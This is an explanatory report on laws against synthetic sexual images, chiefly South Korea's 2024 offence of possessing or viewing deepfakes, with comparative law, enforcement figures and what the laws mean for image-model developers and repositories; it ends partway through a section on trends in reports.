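# Criminalizing possession and viewing of synthetic sexual imagery, and what it means for model developers

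## Which acts can a law on fake sexual images punish?

A synthetic intimate image is an image or video, made or altered by software, that appears to show a real, identifiable adult nude or in a sexual act. People made such fakes with photo editors long before generative AI, but the newer tools are quick and convincing, and need only an ordinary portrait. Governments have responded with new criminal offences, but differ on whom to punish. Since 2024 South Korea has punished people who keep or watch synthetic intimate images. Britain, the United States and Australia mostly punish people who make or share them, and limit possession offences to images of children and a few other categories. The choice also affects model developers, because a company that trains, tests or hosts an image model can end up holding illegal images itself or supplying the means to make them.

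Legal terms for fake sexual images vary by country. Britain's Parliament chose "purported intimate image", the US Congress "digital forgery" and South Korea's legislature "false video". Researchers often write "deepfake pornography" or "non-consensual intimate imagery", and the second term also covers genuine photographs shared without permission. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of images on the social network X, uses a narrower term, "non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery", for AI-made depictions of a real person produced or shared without that person's consent.

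### Adults, children and invented people

Consent determines whether a fake sexual image of an adult is lawful. Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose offences of making and requesting such images came into force in February 2026, the maker commits an offence if the person shown does not consent and the maker does not reasonably believe that she does. In judging that belief, a court considers all the circumstances, including any steps the maker took to find out whether she consented. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the maker wanted to humiliate her or to gratify himself. Bailie (2026) notes in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a comparison of national laws for the Northern Ireland Assembly, that several countries have moved to consent-based offences of this kind.

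Parliament defined the image by how it looks. It must look like a photograph or film of the person and appear to show them as an adult in an intimate state. A cartoon therefore falls outside the definition. Someone who edits a photograph without adding a person or exposing anything it did not already show, for example by brightening a genuine nude, has not "created" an image under the law.

AI child sexual abuse material is sexual imagery of children made or altered with AI, whether or not it depicts a real child. Consent is irrelevant, apart from narrow exceptions that some countries make for teenagers' own pictures, and older statutes usually apply. In Northern Ireland, for example, a 1978 order on "pseudo-photographs" covers indecent fakes of people who are, or appear to be, under 18. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse imagery and works to remove it,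 explains in *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* that British law treats an AI image like a real photograph if it is indistinguishable from one. Less realistic pictures, such as drawings, come under separate rules.

One reason to punish sexual images of a child who does not exist is that the software that made them may have been trained on images of real children being abused. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, cites a 2023 study that found hundreds of images of child sexual abuse in an open dataset that developers had used to train popular image models. Offenders can also use recordings of past abuse to produce new images of the same survivor. Another reason is that investigators who cannot tell a generated child from a real one may spend weeks searching for a victim who does not exist.

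None of this applies to an invented adult. If the woman in the picture does not exist, no one's consent is missing, and the picture is ordinary pornography, subject to any rules a country has for pornography. This is why the offences covering images of adults require a real person in the image, while many of those covering images of children do not.

### How much of it there is, and of whom

About 7 percent of adults in Australia, Britain and the United States have experienced AI-generated image-based abuse since turning 18, according to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026), which reports on a survey of more than 7,200 people led by RMIT University. The figure covers making and sharing fake images as well as threatening to release them. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries that used a narrower question,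 in which 2.2 percent said that someone had generated such images of them.

In the RMIT survey, men reported the abuse at more than twice the rate of women, 10.2 percent compared with 3.8 percent. Counts of what is on the open web show a strong pattern in the opposite direction. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) searched for the names of 5,872 members of national parliaments in the European Union on 160 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked pictures and similar material. The search found one in fourteen of the women and one in five hundred of the men.

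Those numbers include much more than fake nudes. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of search on the European Parliament and found 46 women, about one in six of the women members, and four men. Only eight of the fifty, all women, had manipulated sexual images of them live on a site. Twenty-two appeared on pages that set a politician's portrait or biography next to a link to a nudification tool, which is an app, site or model offered for turning a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Many of the other hits were leftover search results.

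Surveys and web searches probably give different results because they cover different material. A survey can capture images sent privately and threats that nobody else heard about, while a search finds what strangers post about well-known people. Perpetrators' own accounts fit this explanation. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey of 7,231 adults in the same three countries, in which people who had shared fakes more often said that the images showed men (56 percent) than women (41 percent). Their most common targets were current or former sexual partners. We can therefore safely say that publicly circulating fakes overwhelmingly show women, but we can be much less sure about private ones. Women in the RMIT survey also reported worse effects than men, including fear for their safety.

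The IWF has the best data on AI-generated sexual imagery of children. Its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, according to its *AI CSAM Report 2026*. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the IWF's count of still images as 6,310 for the first half of 2026, against 4,512 for all of 2025, with girls in 98 percent of those where analysts recorded age and gender. These counts cover only what analysts found, which depends on where they looked, so they don't measure how much of this material exists.

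### The chain of acts

A legislature can punish supplying the tool used to make a fake nude, requesting the image, making it, sharing it, threatening to share it, possessing it, or viewing it.

Most legislatures punish sharing, but the offences differ in what a prosecutor must prove. In Ireland, the sharer must intend harm or be reckless about causing it. Canada recently added sexual deepfakes to its offence of distributing intimate images without consent, which carries a maximum of ten years in prison. EU member states have until June 2027 to meet a common minimum standard, which also covers threats to share. Threats deserve their own offence because a person can make one without having an image. In the survey Hedrih describes, 0.3 percent of respondents admitted threatening to share altered images that did not exist.

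A law against making fake sexual images also covers people who never show them to anyone. Legislators were slower to criminalize making these images than sharing them, and Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, record that Britain was criticized for banning the sharing of sexual deepfakes but not their creation. Supporters of the offence argue that turning a real woman into a sexual image against her will already violates her, and that a file on a hard drive can leak at any time. Opponents worry about how far the state should reach into what a person does alone, when the person depicted may never learn of it.

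Punishing requests matters because many people who want a fake ask someone else to make it. Shultz cites research on a board of the anonymous forum 4chan where users commissioned deepfakes from one another. Daily activity there nearly tripled between 2025 and 2026, before the board closed in May. Under the British offence, the person who asks is guilty even if nobody makes the image, and wherever in the world the potential maker lives. A post addressed to nobody in particular counts as a request.

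A possession offence punishes somebody who keeps an image without making or sharing it. The Netherlands has one, with a maximum of a year in prison. Florida's is narrower because the keeper must intend to promote the image maliciously, so it in effect punishes preparation for sharing. A viewing offence, such as South Korea's, applies even if the viewer saves nothing. In practice the two can overlap, because phones and browsers often store a temporary copy of what they display.

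A law that punishes viewers of fake sexual images could apply to several times as many people as one that punishes only makers and sharers. In the survey that Hedrih describes, 3.2 percent of respondents had made, shared or threatened to share AI-generated sexual images of someone without permission, while 18 percent had deliberately viewed AI-generated sexual images of famous or ordinary people. Most of the viewers said they had looked out of curiosity. Not all of them would be guilty of a viewing offence, since some of the people shown may have consented.

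A tool offence applies before any image is made. It punishes making, adapting, supplying or possessing software that generates illegal images. Under Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the "thing" supplied may be a program, a data file or an online service. Shultz supports acting this early because, he argues, laws on sharing take effect only after an image has been made and found, and usually after it has spread.

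### Hosted models, open-weight models and fine-tunes

How much a company can do about misuse depends first on where its model runs. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers. The user types a request into a website or app and gets a picture back, but never receives the model itself. The provider can therefore refuse the request, check the picture before delivering it, keep records and close the user's account. According to Hawkins and colleagues, such filters often make non-consensual images harder to produce on hosted models.

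A provider with these powers may still fail to use them well. Shultz cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that xAI's hosted chatbot Grok generated three million sexualised images of people without their consent in January 2026, about 23,000 of them of children.

The publisher of an open-weight model releases its parameters, the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own computer. Stable Diffusion, first released in 2022, and Flux, from 2024, are well-known families of open-weight image models. The publisher does not see what people request or what the model produces, and cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. It controls how the model is used almost entirely before release, by choosing the training images, testing the model and deciding whether to publish it. Licence terms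 formally bind users after release, but the publisher cannot monitor whether they comply.

Users can also train an open-weight model further, producing a fine-tune. Hawkins and colleagues give the harmless example of somebody who wants better pictures of livestock and trains the model on photographs of cows. A popular method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original model unchanged and puts everything new into a small add-on file. This is awkward for the law because the add-on does nothing without the base model, and the base model may never have learned the subject that the add-on teaches. The two may come from people who have never been in contact, and may first be combined on a user's computer.

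Most people get these files from a model repository, a website such as Hugging Face or Civitai where users upload and download models. The site's operators can see a file's name, description, tags and download count, and they can delete it, but they can't see what people do with it after downloading it. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) notes that Civitai prohibits users from publicly sharing explicit content of real people but has no control over a model once somebody has downloaded it.

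Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants intended to depict identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. The variants had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of 2,000 that the researchers examined closely, 96 percent targeted women. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, and judged each variant's purpose from its name, tags and description. Many of the variants, but not all, advertised a sexual use.

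### An invented case

This section uses an invented case to compare the laws. A student, the maker, downloads an open-weight image model and a fine-tune from a repository. He uses them on his own computer to make a fake nude of an adult classmate without her consent or knowledge. He posts the picture to a closed chat group, where everyone knows her and knows that the picture is fake and that she had no part in it. One member, the viewer, looks at the picture in the chat but doesn't save it. Another, the keeper, saves it to his phone. Neither of them asked for the picture or passes it on.

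Three other parties supplied the tools the maker used. The publisher trained the model for general use and released its weights. The fine-tune's author trained an add-on that makes the model better at generating nudity, and uploaded it. The repository hosted the add-on, and the maker downloaded it there. None of them knew of the classmate or saw what the maker requested or generated.

In a variant of the case the classmate is 16, and every other fact stays the same.

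## What does South Korea's 2024 law on possession and viewing say?

South Korea's offences on synthetic intimate images are in Article 14-2 of the Act on Special Cases Concerning the Punishment of Sexual Crimes, which supplements the Criminal Act. The National Assembly created the article in 2020 and rewrote it in September 2024. The new offence of possessing or viewing a fake relies on the article's older definition of an illegal image.

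### The law before 2024

The 2020 version made it an offence to edit, combine or process a photograph, video or recording of someone's face, body or voice, against that person's will, into a form that could arouse sexual desire or shame. The maximum penalty was five years in prison or a fine of 50 million won. Cho reported in *Maximum 7 Years Imprisonment for Commercial Deepfake Pornographic Composites* that the maximum was seven years for people who distributed such images for profit.

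The maker also had to act "for the purpose of distribution". Someone who made fakes of a colleague only for himself did not violate this article, and a maker whom police caught before he shared anything could deny that he meant to. Han (2024), *미디어 플랫폼 속 성적 인격권 침해*, studied 124 first-instance judgments on such fakes. Han found that the purpose of distribution was decisive for guilt and that courts tended to read the requirement strictly, according to Baek and Park (2025), *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제*, a report for the women's and family foundation of Gyeonggi province. The judgments cover only cases that reached court, so we can't use them to count the makers whose cases police or prosecutors dropped for lack of proof.

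The Korean definition is wider than the British one because the image does not have to look real. Most of the fakes in Han's cases were crude composites. The definition is narrower in requiring an existing recording of the person. Baek and Park conclude that it does not cover sexual images generated without an original, even when they depict a particular person. This gap matters for image models because a fine-tune can learn a woman's face from photographs and produce a picture that is not an edited copy of any of them. A prosecutor could argue that training on the photographs counts as "processing" them, and the law's text leaves this unclear.

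Until 2024, merely viewing or possessing a sexual deepfake of an adult was not an offence in South Korea. Jo and Jang's *Ex-Girlfriend and Unspecified Women’s Sexual Exploitation ‘Deepfake’ Viewers Cannot Be Punished* describes a man who put his former girlfriend's face on another person's body and spread the result on Instagram. Police arrested him, but the people who viewed the material could be punished only if it showed a minor.

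Parliament had already made it a crime in May 2020 to possess, buy, store or view genuine sexual footage that was filmed illegally, with a maximum penalty of three years in prison or a fine of 30 million won. It acted after the "Nth Room" case, in which men ran chat rooms on the messaging app Telegram to trade sexual footage they had extorted from women and girls. *Evaluation of Digital Sex Crime Legislation and Platform Liability*, a column in the Korean newspaper The Asia Business Daily, conceded that people might debate whether the penalties were proportionate but said there was a social consensus behind them. Viewing fake sexual videos of women still carried no penalty for another four years.

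### The Telegram cases and the vote

Kim's *Shades of Deepfake, Digital Sex Crimes and Minor Protection* dates the start of the reform to 19 August 2024, when a series of deepfake cases at universities began to emerge. In the Inha University case, fifteen men used photographs of 17 women students to make about 90 fakes, which they posted to Telegram about 270 times. Earlier that year, the press had reported on two Seoul National University graduates who made about 2,000 fakes of 61 women, including twelve from the same university, and distributed them in dozens of Telegram groups.

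The alarm then spread to schools, and on 25 August a list of those where pupils might be victims began to circulate online. The education ministry counted 617 victims in schools between January and 6 September, 588 of them pupils, according to Baek and Park. Classmates could recognise these victims, whereas most earlier publicity had concerned singers and actresses. The law at the time could not be used against most members of the chat rooms, who had neither made nor posted anything.

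The National Assembly passed the amendment on 26 September, 38 days after the first of the August cases. The vote was 241 to 0 with 8 abstentions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Possession or Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Material Punishable by Imprisonment*. The Cabinet approved the amendment on 10 October. Prime Minister Han Duck-soo said that many offenders were teenagers who did not realise how serious the crime was, and that the authorities must not overlook offences committed out of "mere curiosity", according to the same newspaper's *Government Strengthens Sentences for Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Materials*. The law took effect on 16 October, the day the government promulgated it.

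### Offences and penalties

The amendment deleted the words "for the purpose of distribution" from the offence of making a fake, so making one is now a crime even if nobody else ever sees it. It also added a paragraph making it a crime to possess, buy, store or view a fake. Parliament copied this paragraph from the 2020 offence on illegally filmed material, keeping the same four verbs and maximum penalty and changing only the kind of image.

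The table lists the old and new rules alongside those for "child and youth sexual exploitation material", which come from a separate statute, the Act on the Protection of Children and Youth against Sex Offenses.

| Act | Fake, until 15 October 2024 | Fake, since 16 October 2024 | Child and youth sexual exploitation material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making | Up to 5 years or 50 million won, if for distribution | Up to 7 years or 50 million won, whatever the purpose | Life, or at least 5 years |
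| Distributing | Up to 5 years or 50 million won | Up to 7 years or 50 million won | At least 3 years |
| Distributing for profit | Up to 7 years | At least 3 years | At least 5 years |
| Possessing, buying, storing or viewing | No offence | Up to 3 years or 30 million won | At least 1 year (buying, possessing or viewing) |
| Threatening someone with the image | No specific offence | At least 1 year | At least 3 years |

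Thirty million won was about $22,500 at the time. The maximum penalty rises by half for habitual makers and distributors, but not for people who only possess or view. The paragraph on possession also covers copies, and copies of copies. It applies even if the person shown agreed to the fake at first, as long as they did not agree to its later distribution.

### Did "knowingly" survive?

On 25 September, the day before the vote, the Assembly's Legislation and Judiciary Committee added the word "knowingly" to the paragraph on possession and viewing. The members were responding to a worry that police might investigate people who had stored or watched a fake without realising what it was, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Possession and Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Crime Material Punished* (2024). The Korea Times' *Parliamentary committee passes bill imposing imprisonment* also describes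 the change as protecting people who stored or viewed such material "unknowingly".

Press accounts of the vote contradict each other. Lee (2024), in *Rival lawmakers pass livelihood bills despite ongoing clash over media, union legislation*, and Jung (2024), in *Assembly passes bills to toughen punishment for deepfake sex crimes*, reported that the bill protected unknowing viewers. But the Asia Business Daily reported that before the plenary session the opposition proposed deleting the word that protected them, and that the Assembly agreed. The newspaper concluded that the state could now punish people who did not know they were watching a deepfake.

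The enacted law does not contain the word "knowingly", so the deletion succeeded. Baek and Park reproduce the official wording from before and after the amendment, and the new paragraph covers anyone who possesses, buys, stores or views an illegal fake. Lee and Jung were probably working from the committee's version. Lee's article also gives three years as the minimum sentence, but it is the maximum.

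But the newspaper's conclusion does not follow from the deletion. Under Article 13 of South Korea's *Criminal Act*, a person who was unaware of the facts that make an act a crime is not guilty unless a statute provides otherwise. Article 14-2 makes no such exception. Prosecutors must therefore prove intent even without the deleted word, so viewing is not a strict liability offence, meaning one that needs no proof of what the defendant intended or knew.

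The Supreme Court has since applied this reasoning to possession. In *2026도541* (2026), it described the offence as starting when somebody begins to hold an image "knowing" that it is an illegal fake. The case did not involve viewing, but courts would probably treat viewing the same way, because it appears in the same sentence of the statute and comes under the same general rule.

Intent in Korean law includes conditional intent, which means recognising that something may well be true and going ahead anyway. Someone who opens a file with an innocent name, or who watches what looks like ordinary pornography with no reason to suspect that the face belongs to someone else, does not have even conditional intent. Someone who joins a chat room set up for trading fakes of students at a named university would struggle to claim ignorance. The same should apply to consent. A fake is illegal because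 the person shown did not agree to it, so the viewer must at least have realised that she probably had not.

Although "knowingly" only repeated the general rule, opponents argued that it would clash with existing law and legal terminology. The parallel offence on illegally filmed material does not contain the word. If the new offence had included it, a court might have inferred that the older one required less. Deleting the word probably changed little about what prosecutors must prove at trial. The committee's worry about investigations is harder to dismiss, because the police may search a suspect's phone long before anyone establishes what he knew.

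### Files saved before the law

Article 1 of the *형법* (2023), the Korean text of the Criminal Act, provides that an act is judged by the law in force when it was committed. Saving a fake in 2019 was therefore not a possession offence. It was less clear how the 2024 law applied to someone who had saved a fake years earlier, kept it on his phone and never opened it again.

The defendant in the Supreme Court's 2026 case had done roughly that. Between May 2019 and December 2020 he stored 195 fakes on his phone. He made the first one, a composite with the face of a woman from his university course, before Article 14-2 existed. He still had the images when investigators seized them on 16 December 2024, two months after possession became a crime. He had also kept 113 illegally filmed videos and pictures from before the 2020 offence.

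The appeal court acquitted him of possessing both sets. It held that old files could become criminal only if the owner did something new after the law changed to maintain or strengthen his control over them, and that prosecutors had not proved he had. The Supreme Court overturned that ruling on 30 April 2026 and sent the case back. It classed possession as a continuing crime, which lasts from the moment a person knowingly takes control of the image until that control ends, so no new act is necessary. The court excluded the years before each offence came into force, but held that the defendant could be punished for keeping the fakes from 16 October 2024 onwards.

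Anyone with such a file therefore had to delete it by the day the law took effect, twenty days after the vote. Viewing normally ends when the person stops looking, so someone who watched a fake on 15 October, before the law took effect, and saved nothing committed no offence.

Baek and Park summarise a 2025 article by Jeong Kyung-hwan that criticises the amendment on constitutional grounds. Jeong thinks it conflicts with freedom of expression, and doubts that it defines the offences clearly enough or matches punishment to each person's fault. He wants parliament to specify what counts as sexually exploitative material, how much editing is necessary and whether the victim must be identifiable. The Supreme Court's judgment does not address these questions because the appeal concerned when possession begins and ends.

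### When the person shown is a minor

The rules on child and youth sexual exploitation material are much harsher. A court can fine somebody who views a fake of an adult, but the minimum sentence for viewing child and youth material is a year in prison. Making such material carries at least five years, close to the seven-year maximum for making fakes of adults.

However, a fake of a real child does not automatically fall under the harsher statute. The Supreme Court addressed this in *2024도17801* (2025), where the defendant had, among other things, combined a minor's face with the body of an unidentified woman. The statute covers material in which a child appears, and material containing a person or "representation" that viewers would clearly recognise as a child. The court held that a composite does not belong to the first group, because it shows a created image rather than the child herself.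 It can belong to the second if it depicts sexual conduct. Courts must then weigh everything the picture conveys, including the figure's appearance and physical development, the person's real age and identity, how the picture was made and the setting it shows.

The court agreed that the pictures in this case did not qualify, without explaining which factor was missing, and upheld a conviction under Article 14-2 instead. The judgment is from August 2025, so lower courts have had little time to work out which pictures qualify. The same picture of a child can expose its maker to a minimum sentence of five years or a maximum of seven, depending on how a court interprets the figure in it.

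### Undercover policing

Closed chat rooms are hard to investigate from outside. Korean police could already work undercover when the victims were minors, and on 14 November 2024 the Assembly extended this power to digital sex crimes against adults. Of the 273 members present, 272 voted for the bill, according to The Star's *When adults too need protection* (2024).

The extension took effect on 4 June 2025. Officers may conceal that they are police or adopt a false identity. The Star reported that the procedure requires a prosecutor's request and a court's approval, but officers may start without prior approval in an emergency. The amendment also limits how officers may use the evidence they collect, and gives the National Police Commission and the Assembly oversight of the operations.

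### The invented case in South Korea

The maker commits two offences by creating the picture against his classmate's will and posting it, even to a closed group. Each carries up to seven years in prison. The old law would probably have caught him too, since posting the picture is good evidence that he made it for distribution. If he had kept the picture to himself, he would probably be liable only under the 2024 amendment. His best defence may be that the model generated her likeness without editing any original, which is the gap that Baek and Park identify. If he worked from a photograph of her, the article plainly applies.

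Before 16 October 2024, a person who viewed a fake sexual picture of a classmate in a chat group committed no offence. He now faces up to three years in prison or a fine of 30 million won, even if he never asked for the picture or saved it. Intent is easy to show because he knows the classmate, knows that the picture is fake and knows that she had no part in it. Proving that he looked is harder, because belonging to a chat group is not the same as viewing what appears there. A member who scrolled past the picture could argue that he never meant to view it, and the statute does not specify how long a person must look.

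Someone who keeps a file faces the same maximum penalty as someone who only views it, but the possession offence continues for as long as the file stays on their phone. Deleting the file ends the offence, though they have still committed it. They are also easier to convict, because the file itself is evidence.

If the classmate is 16, the penalties depend on whether a court classes the picture as child and youth sexual exploitation material. If it does, the maker faces at least five years in prison, and the viewer and the keeper at least one year each. If it does not, Article 14-2 applies to all three as though she were an adult. Everyone in the chat knows her age, but that would not settle the question, because her real age is only one of the factors the court must weigh.

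## What has enforcement in South Korea produced?

South Korean police have reported on two yearly crackdowns since the 2024 law took effect, and they caught about 3,500 people for online sex crimes in each. In the first, 1,438 people were suspects in deepfake cases. The police have not published how many suspects only kept or watched a fake, so it is not certain whether the new offence is being used against ordinary viewers or mainly adds a charge against people who also made or shared fakes. The available evidence suggests the second.

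### What the police counted

Korean police statements use two words that English-language newspapers often translate as "arrest". *Geomgeo*, which is closer to "caught", means that police identified a suspect and opened a case against him. *Gusok*, or "detained", means that a court approved holding him in custody. Police detain about one in twenty of the people they catch for these crimes.

The figures from before the 2024 law are low. Police received 793 reports of deepfake crimes between 2021 and July 2024, and arrested and prosecuted 16 people, according to The Star's *South Korean police to invest millions to prevent deepfakes* (2024). The 16 probably include only suspects whom police detained. Baek and Park give yearly totals of 156, 160 and 180 reports for 2021 to 2023, then 964 for 2024. If both sets of figures come from the same police series, police received 297 reports in the first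 seven months of 2024 and 667 in the last five, after the Telegram cases became a scandal.

Police also count recorded offences, separately from reports. For 2024, Baek and Park give 550, Yoon's *Deepfake, other digital sex crimes by South Korean teens nearly double* (2025) gives 548, and Edaily's *가짜라 피해 없다?…"딥페이크 재범 방지, 인지왜곡 바로잡아야"* (2026) gives 565, all far below the 964 reports.

The later figures come from several police announcements. The Asia Business Daily's *Police Arrest 506 Deepfake Sexual Crime Suspects and Detain 23 This Year* covers 2024 up to the end of October, and the same newspaper's *Police Arrest 963 for Deepfake Sexual Crimes* covers the special crackdown that began on 28 August 2024. The main sources for the two yearly crackdowns are Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025) and Kim Arin's *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력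 사범 3430명 무더기 검거* (2026). A dash in the table means these reports give no figure.

| Period | Crimes covered | Reported | Solved | People caught | Detained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–October 2024 | Deepfake sex crimes | – | – | 506 | 23 |
| 28 August 2024–31 March 2025 | Deepfake sex crimes | – | – | 963 | 59 |
| November 2024–October 2025 | All online sex crimes | 4,413 | 3,411 | 3,557 | 221 |
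| November 2024–October 2025 | Fakes under Article 14-2 | 1,553 | – | – | – |
| November 2024–October 2025 | All deepfakes, including child material | 1,827 | 1,462 | 1,438 | 72 |
| 17 November 2025–31 October 2026 | All online sex crimes | 4,411 | 3,267 | 3,430 | 148 |
| 17 November 2025–31 October 2026 | Fakes under Article 14-2 | 1,168 | – | – | – |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. The 72 detentions in deepfake cases come from The Star's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes*.

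The two deepfake totals for 2024–25, 1,553 and 1,827, are compatible. Police divided the 4,413 reported crimes, of which they solved 3,411, into four types: deepfakes (1,553, or 35.2 percent of reported crimes), child and youth sexual exploitation material (1,513), illegally filmed footage (857) and other illegal sexual content (490). The total of 1,827 also includes 274 deepfakes that police had filed under child and youth material. The Korea Herald reported that police counted deepfakes of minors in both categories, but the four types add up to exactly 4,413, so the double counting must be between the child category and the separate total of 1,827.

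The 2026 announcement gives 1,168 deepfake crimes for the whole crackdown but 1,176 for January to October 2026 alone, which is a shorter period. The figures from a year earlier have the same discrepancy, with 1,603 for January to October 2025 and 1,553 for the full twelve months. The ten-month counts probably include deepfakes of minors and the others do not, although the police have not confirmed this. Both measures fell. The ten-month count dropped by 26 percent, and the narrower count dropped by about a fifth per day, a rate that adjusts for the second crackdown being 16 days shorter.

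ThreatCluster's *South Korea Arrests 419 Suspects in Major Deepfake Crime Crackdown* (2026), an automatic summary of a Korean newspaper report, says that police caught 419 people between January and July 2026, which would be half the monthly rate of 2024–25. This figure can't safely be compared with those in the table. The summary doesn't define the crimes it covers, and it links the arrests to a police detection tool, so the 419 may be only the suspects in cases where police used it.

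### Charges for keeping or watching alone

Police list buying, possessing and viewing among the targets of each crackdown but publish one total for all suspects. Jang Ha-young (2026), in *사이버성폭력 사범 1506명 검거…절반이 10대*, reports 1,506 suspects for the six months from 17 November 2025, including people who ran distribution networks and people who watched.

The Asia Business Daily's *Police Apprehend 93 in Three Months Through Undercover Investigations* gives the closest published breakdown, which covers only undercover investigations. Between September 2021 and the summer of 2025, these investigations led police to 2,171 suspects, of whom 530 (24.4 percent) faced charges of buying, possessing or viewing. We can't apply that share to fakes of adults because it covers every kind of illegal sexual material, and until June 2025 officers could work undercover only in cases with minors as victims, where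 viewing was already a crime.

In the same data, only 25 of the 765 undercover operations were mainly about buying, possessing or viewing, while 591 were about distribution. Most of the 530 people were therefore probably customers whom police found while investigating a seller.

Individual cases fit this pattern. The Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Reported at an Average of 12.66 Cases per Day* reports that in 2024 police caught two people who had sold deepfakes through a Telegram channel, then booked 24 customers who had bought and watched the videos. Police announced this in September, before buying or watching a fake of an adult was an offence, so the bookings must have relied on another law, probably the one on child material. In the latest crackdown, Kim Arin reports, police caught a man in his twenties who had advertised fakes made from photographs of customers' acquaintances,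 and 112 men who had sent him pictures and bought the results. Those men did much more than watch, and some may have ordered before buying became a crime in October 2024, although prosecutors could argue that a customer who commissions a fake takes part in making it.

In two 2026 cases, possession was one accusation among several. The Supreme Court judgment of April 2026 on old files lists nine offences, and possessing fakes comes last, after making or distributing them and possessing child material. *‘AI 성착취물 유포’ 현직 경찰관 구속* (Chae, 2026) describes a serving Seoul police officer whom investigators detained in September 2026 with about 5,600 illegal files. He is accused of possessing, making and distributing fakes. Two cases prove little about the rest, but there is a practical reason to expect more like them. Police usually need grounds to seize a phone, and evidence that its owner made or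 shared something provides them, whereas a person who only watched leaves much less evidence.

There are also far more possible viewers than suspects. The Star describes a 15-year-old boy who made 590 fake videos of female celebrities and distributed them through three Telegram channels with more than 800 users. That is more than half the number of people police caught in deepfake cases nationwide in a year. Not all the users will have watched, and some may have joined more than one channel, but police are probably catching only a tiny share of viewers.

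### How police find suspects

Police say they established cooperation with Telegram in October 2024. According to The Asia Business Daily's report on the 963 suspects, this helped them catch the alleged leader of a ring known as the "vigilante group" in January 2025. It is unclear how often Telegram hands over data. The best available figure, from The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*, covers foreign messaging services and platforms together. Police sent them 26,697 requests for data and received about 15,466 replies, or 58 percent.

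Undercover work has grown quickly since the law extended it to cases with adult victims. In the six months from November 2025 officers ran 377 operations, 246 percent more than a year earlier, according to Jang Yoo-ha (2026), in *성착취물 유포·시청 등 1506명 검거…위장수사 246% 늘었다*. By the end of October 2026 the total had reached 879 operations and 877 suspects, of whom police detained 32. In December 2025 police in Busan obtained a court's permission to enter Telegram rooms under false identities, and found the Seoul officer sharing fakes there.

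Software has a more limited role. In 2024 the police budgeted 2.7 billion won (about $2 million) a year until 2027 for technology that detects fabricated images and voices. The government has also built its own analysis model, trained on about 2.31 million items of deepfake data, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deepfakes Tracked by AI... Government Develops Analysis Model*. Three government bodies agreed in 2026 to use it together on sexual crimes, according to the newspaper's *Government to Use 'AI Deepfake Analysis Model' to Respond to Sexual Crimes* (2026). Such a tool can help show that a video is fake, which matters because genuine footage falls under a different article of the law. It does not reveal who watched the video, so for that police need a platform's records, a payment trail, an undercover officer or a seized phone.

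### Teenagers and children under 14

Teenagers made up 81 percent of deepfake suspects in the first ten months of 2024 (411 of 506) and 69 percent in the crackdown that ended in March 2025 (669 of 963). Their share fell to about 62 percent in the year to October 2025 and 59 percent in the year to October 2026. The early cases centred on schools, so part of the decline may only reflect a wider search by police. Teenagers made up 44 percent of suspects for all online sex crimes in the latest crackdown.

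Police attribute the high share of teenagers to their ease with digital tools and to how simple those tools have become. Many pupils also take the matter lightly. In an education ministry survey of 2,145 pupils, 62.2 percent of those in middle school and 47.7 percent of those in high school said that people made deepfakes as a prank, according to Yoon. Baek and Park draw a different conclusion from the same survey, arguing that teenagers already understand that these acts are crimes and that victims suffer, so repeating the message won't achieve much. They want schools to teach pupils what to do as bystanders when a fake of somebody they know appears. Such lessons now have to account for pupils who may have committed an offence by deliberately opening the picture and may hesitate to report it.

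Children under 14 are not criminally liable in South Korea, but police still investigate them and include them in their totals. They accounted for 78 of the 506 suspects in the first ten months of 2024, and 72 of the 963 in the crackdown that overlapped with that period. A family court can impose protective measures on children aged 10 to 13, from parental supervision to two years in a juvenile reformatory, without giving them a criminal record. Children under 10 face no such measures. Prosecutors can send suspects aged 14 to 18 to either an ordinary criminal trial or the family court. A large share of the suspects in the police figures will therefore never receive the prison terms or fines in the 2024 law.

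### Sentences

Neither the courts nor the justice ministry appears to have published a national breakdown of sentences under the 2024 law, so it is unclear how many offenders were imprisoned, given suspended terms, fined or dealt with in family court. Individual sentences vary widely. New Lines Magazine's *The Gendered Battle Over Digital Sexual Abuse in South Korea* reports that a man who distributed fakes of fellow university students received ten years, at the time the longest sentence for such a crime. The maximum for making or distributing a fake is seven years, so the court must have punished him for several offences together.

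Before the Seoul police officer joined the force, prosecutors suspended his indictment in a similar case, according to Edaily's *지인들 알몸 합성해 뿌린 '그놈'…잡고 보니 동대문서 경찰* (2026). In South Korea, this means that prosecutors consider the evidence sufficient but decide not to put the suspect on trial. Police accuse him of continuing to offend after he became an officer.

Prison is unlikely for a person guilty only of possession or viewing. Judges can choose a fine instead, and Korean law generally allows them to suspend prison terms of up to three years, the maximum for this offence. Police did not detain any of the 24 customers in the 2024 Telegram case.

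### Why the numbers rose and then fell

The first jump in reports was too fast to reflect a change in how many people were making fakes. Police received 1.85 reports a day before the crackdown began on 28 August 2024 and 12.66 a day over the next four weeks. Reports peaked at 17.57 a day in the week of 7 to 13 September. Lists of affected schools were circulating at the time, and pupils were checking whether their schools were on them. Many of these reports must have concerned fakes that already existed.

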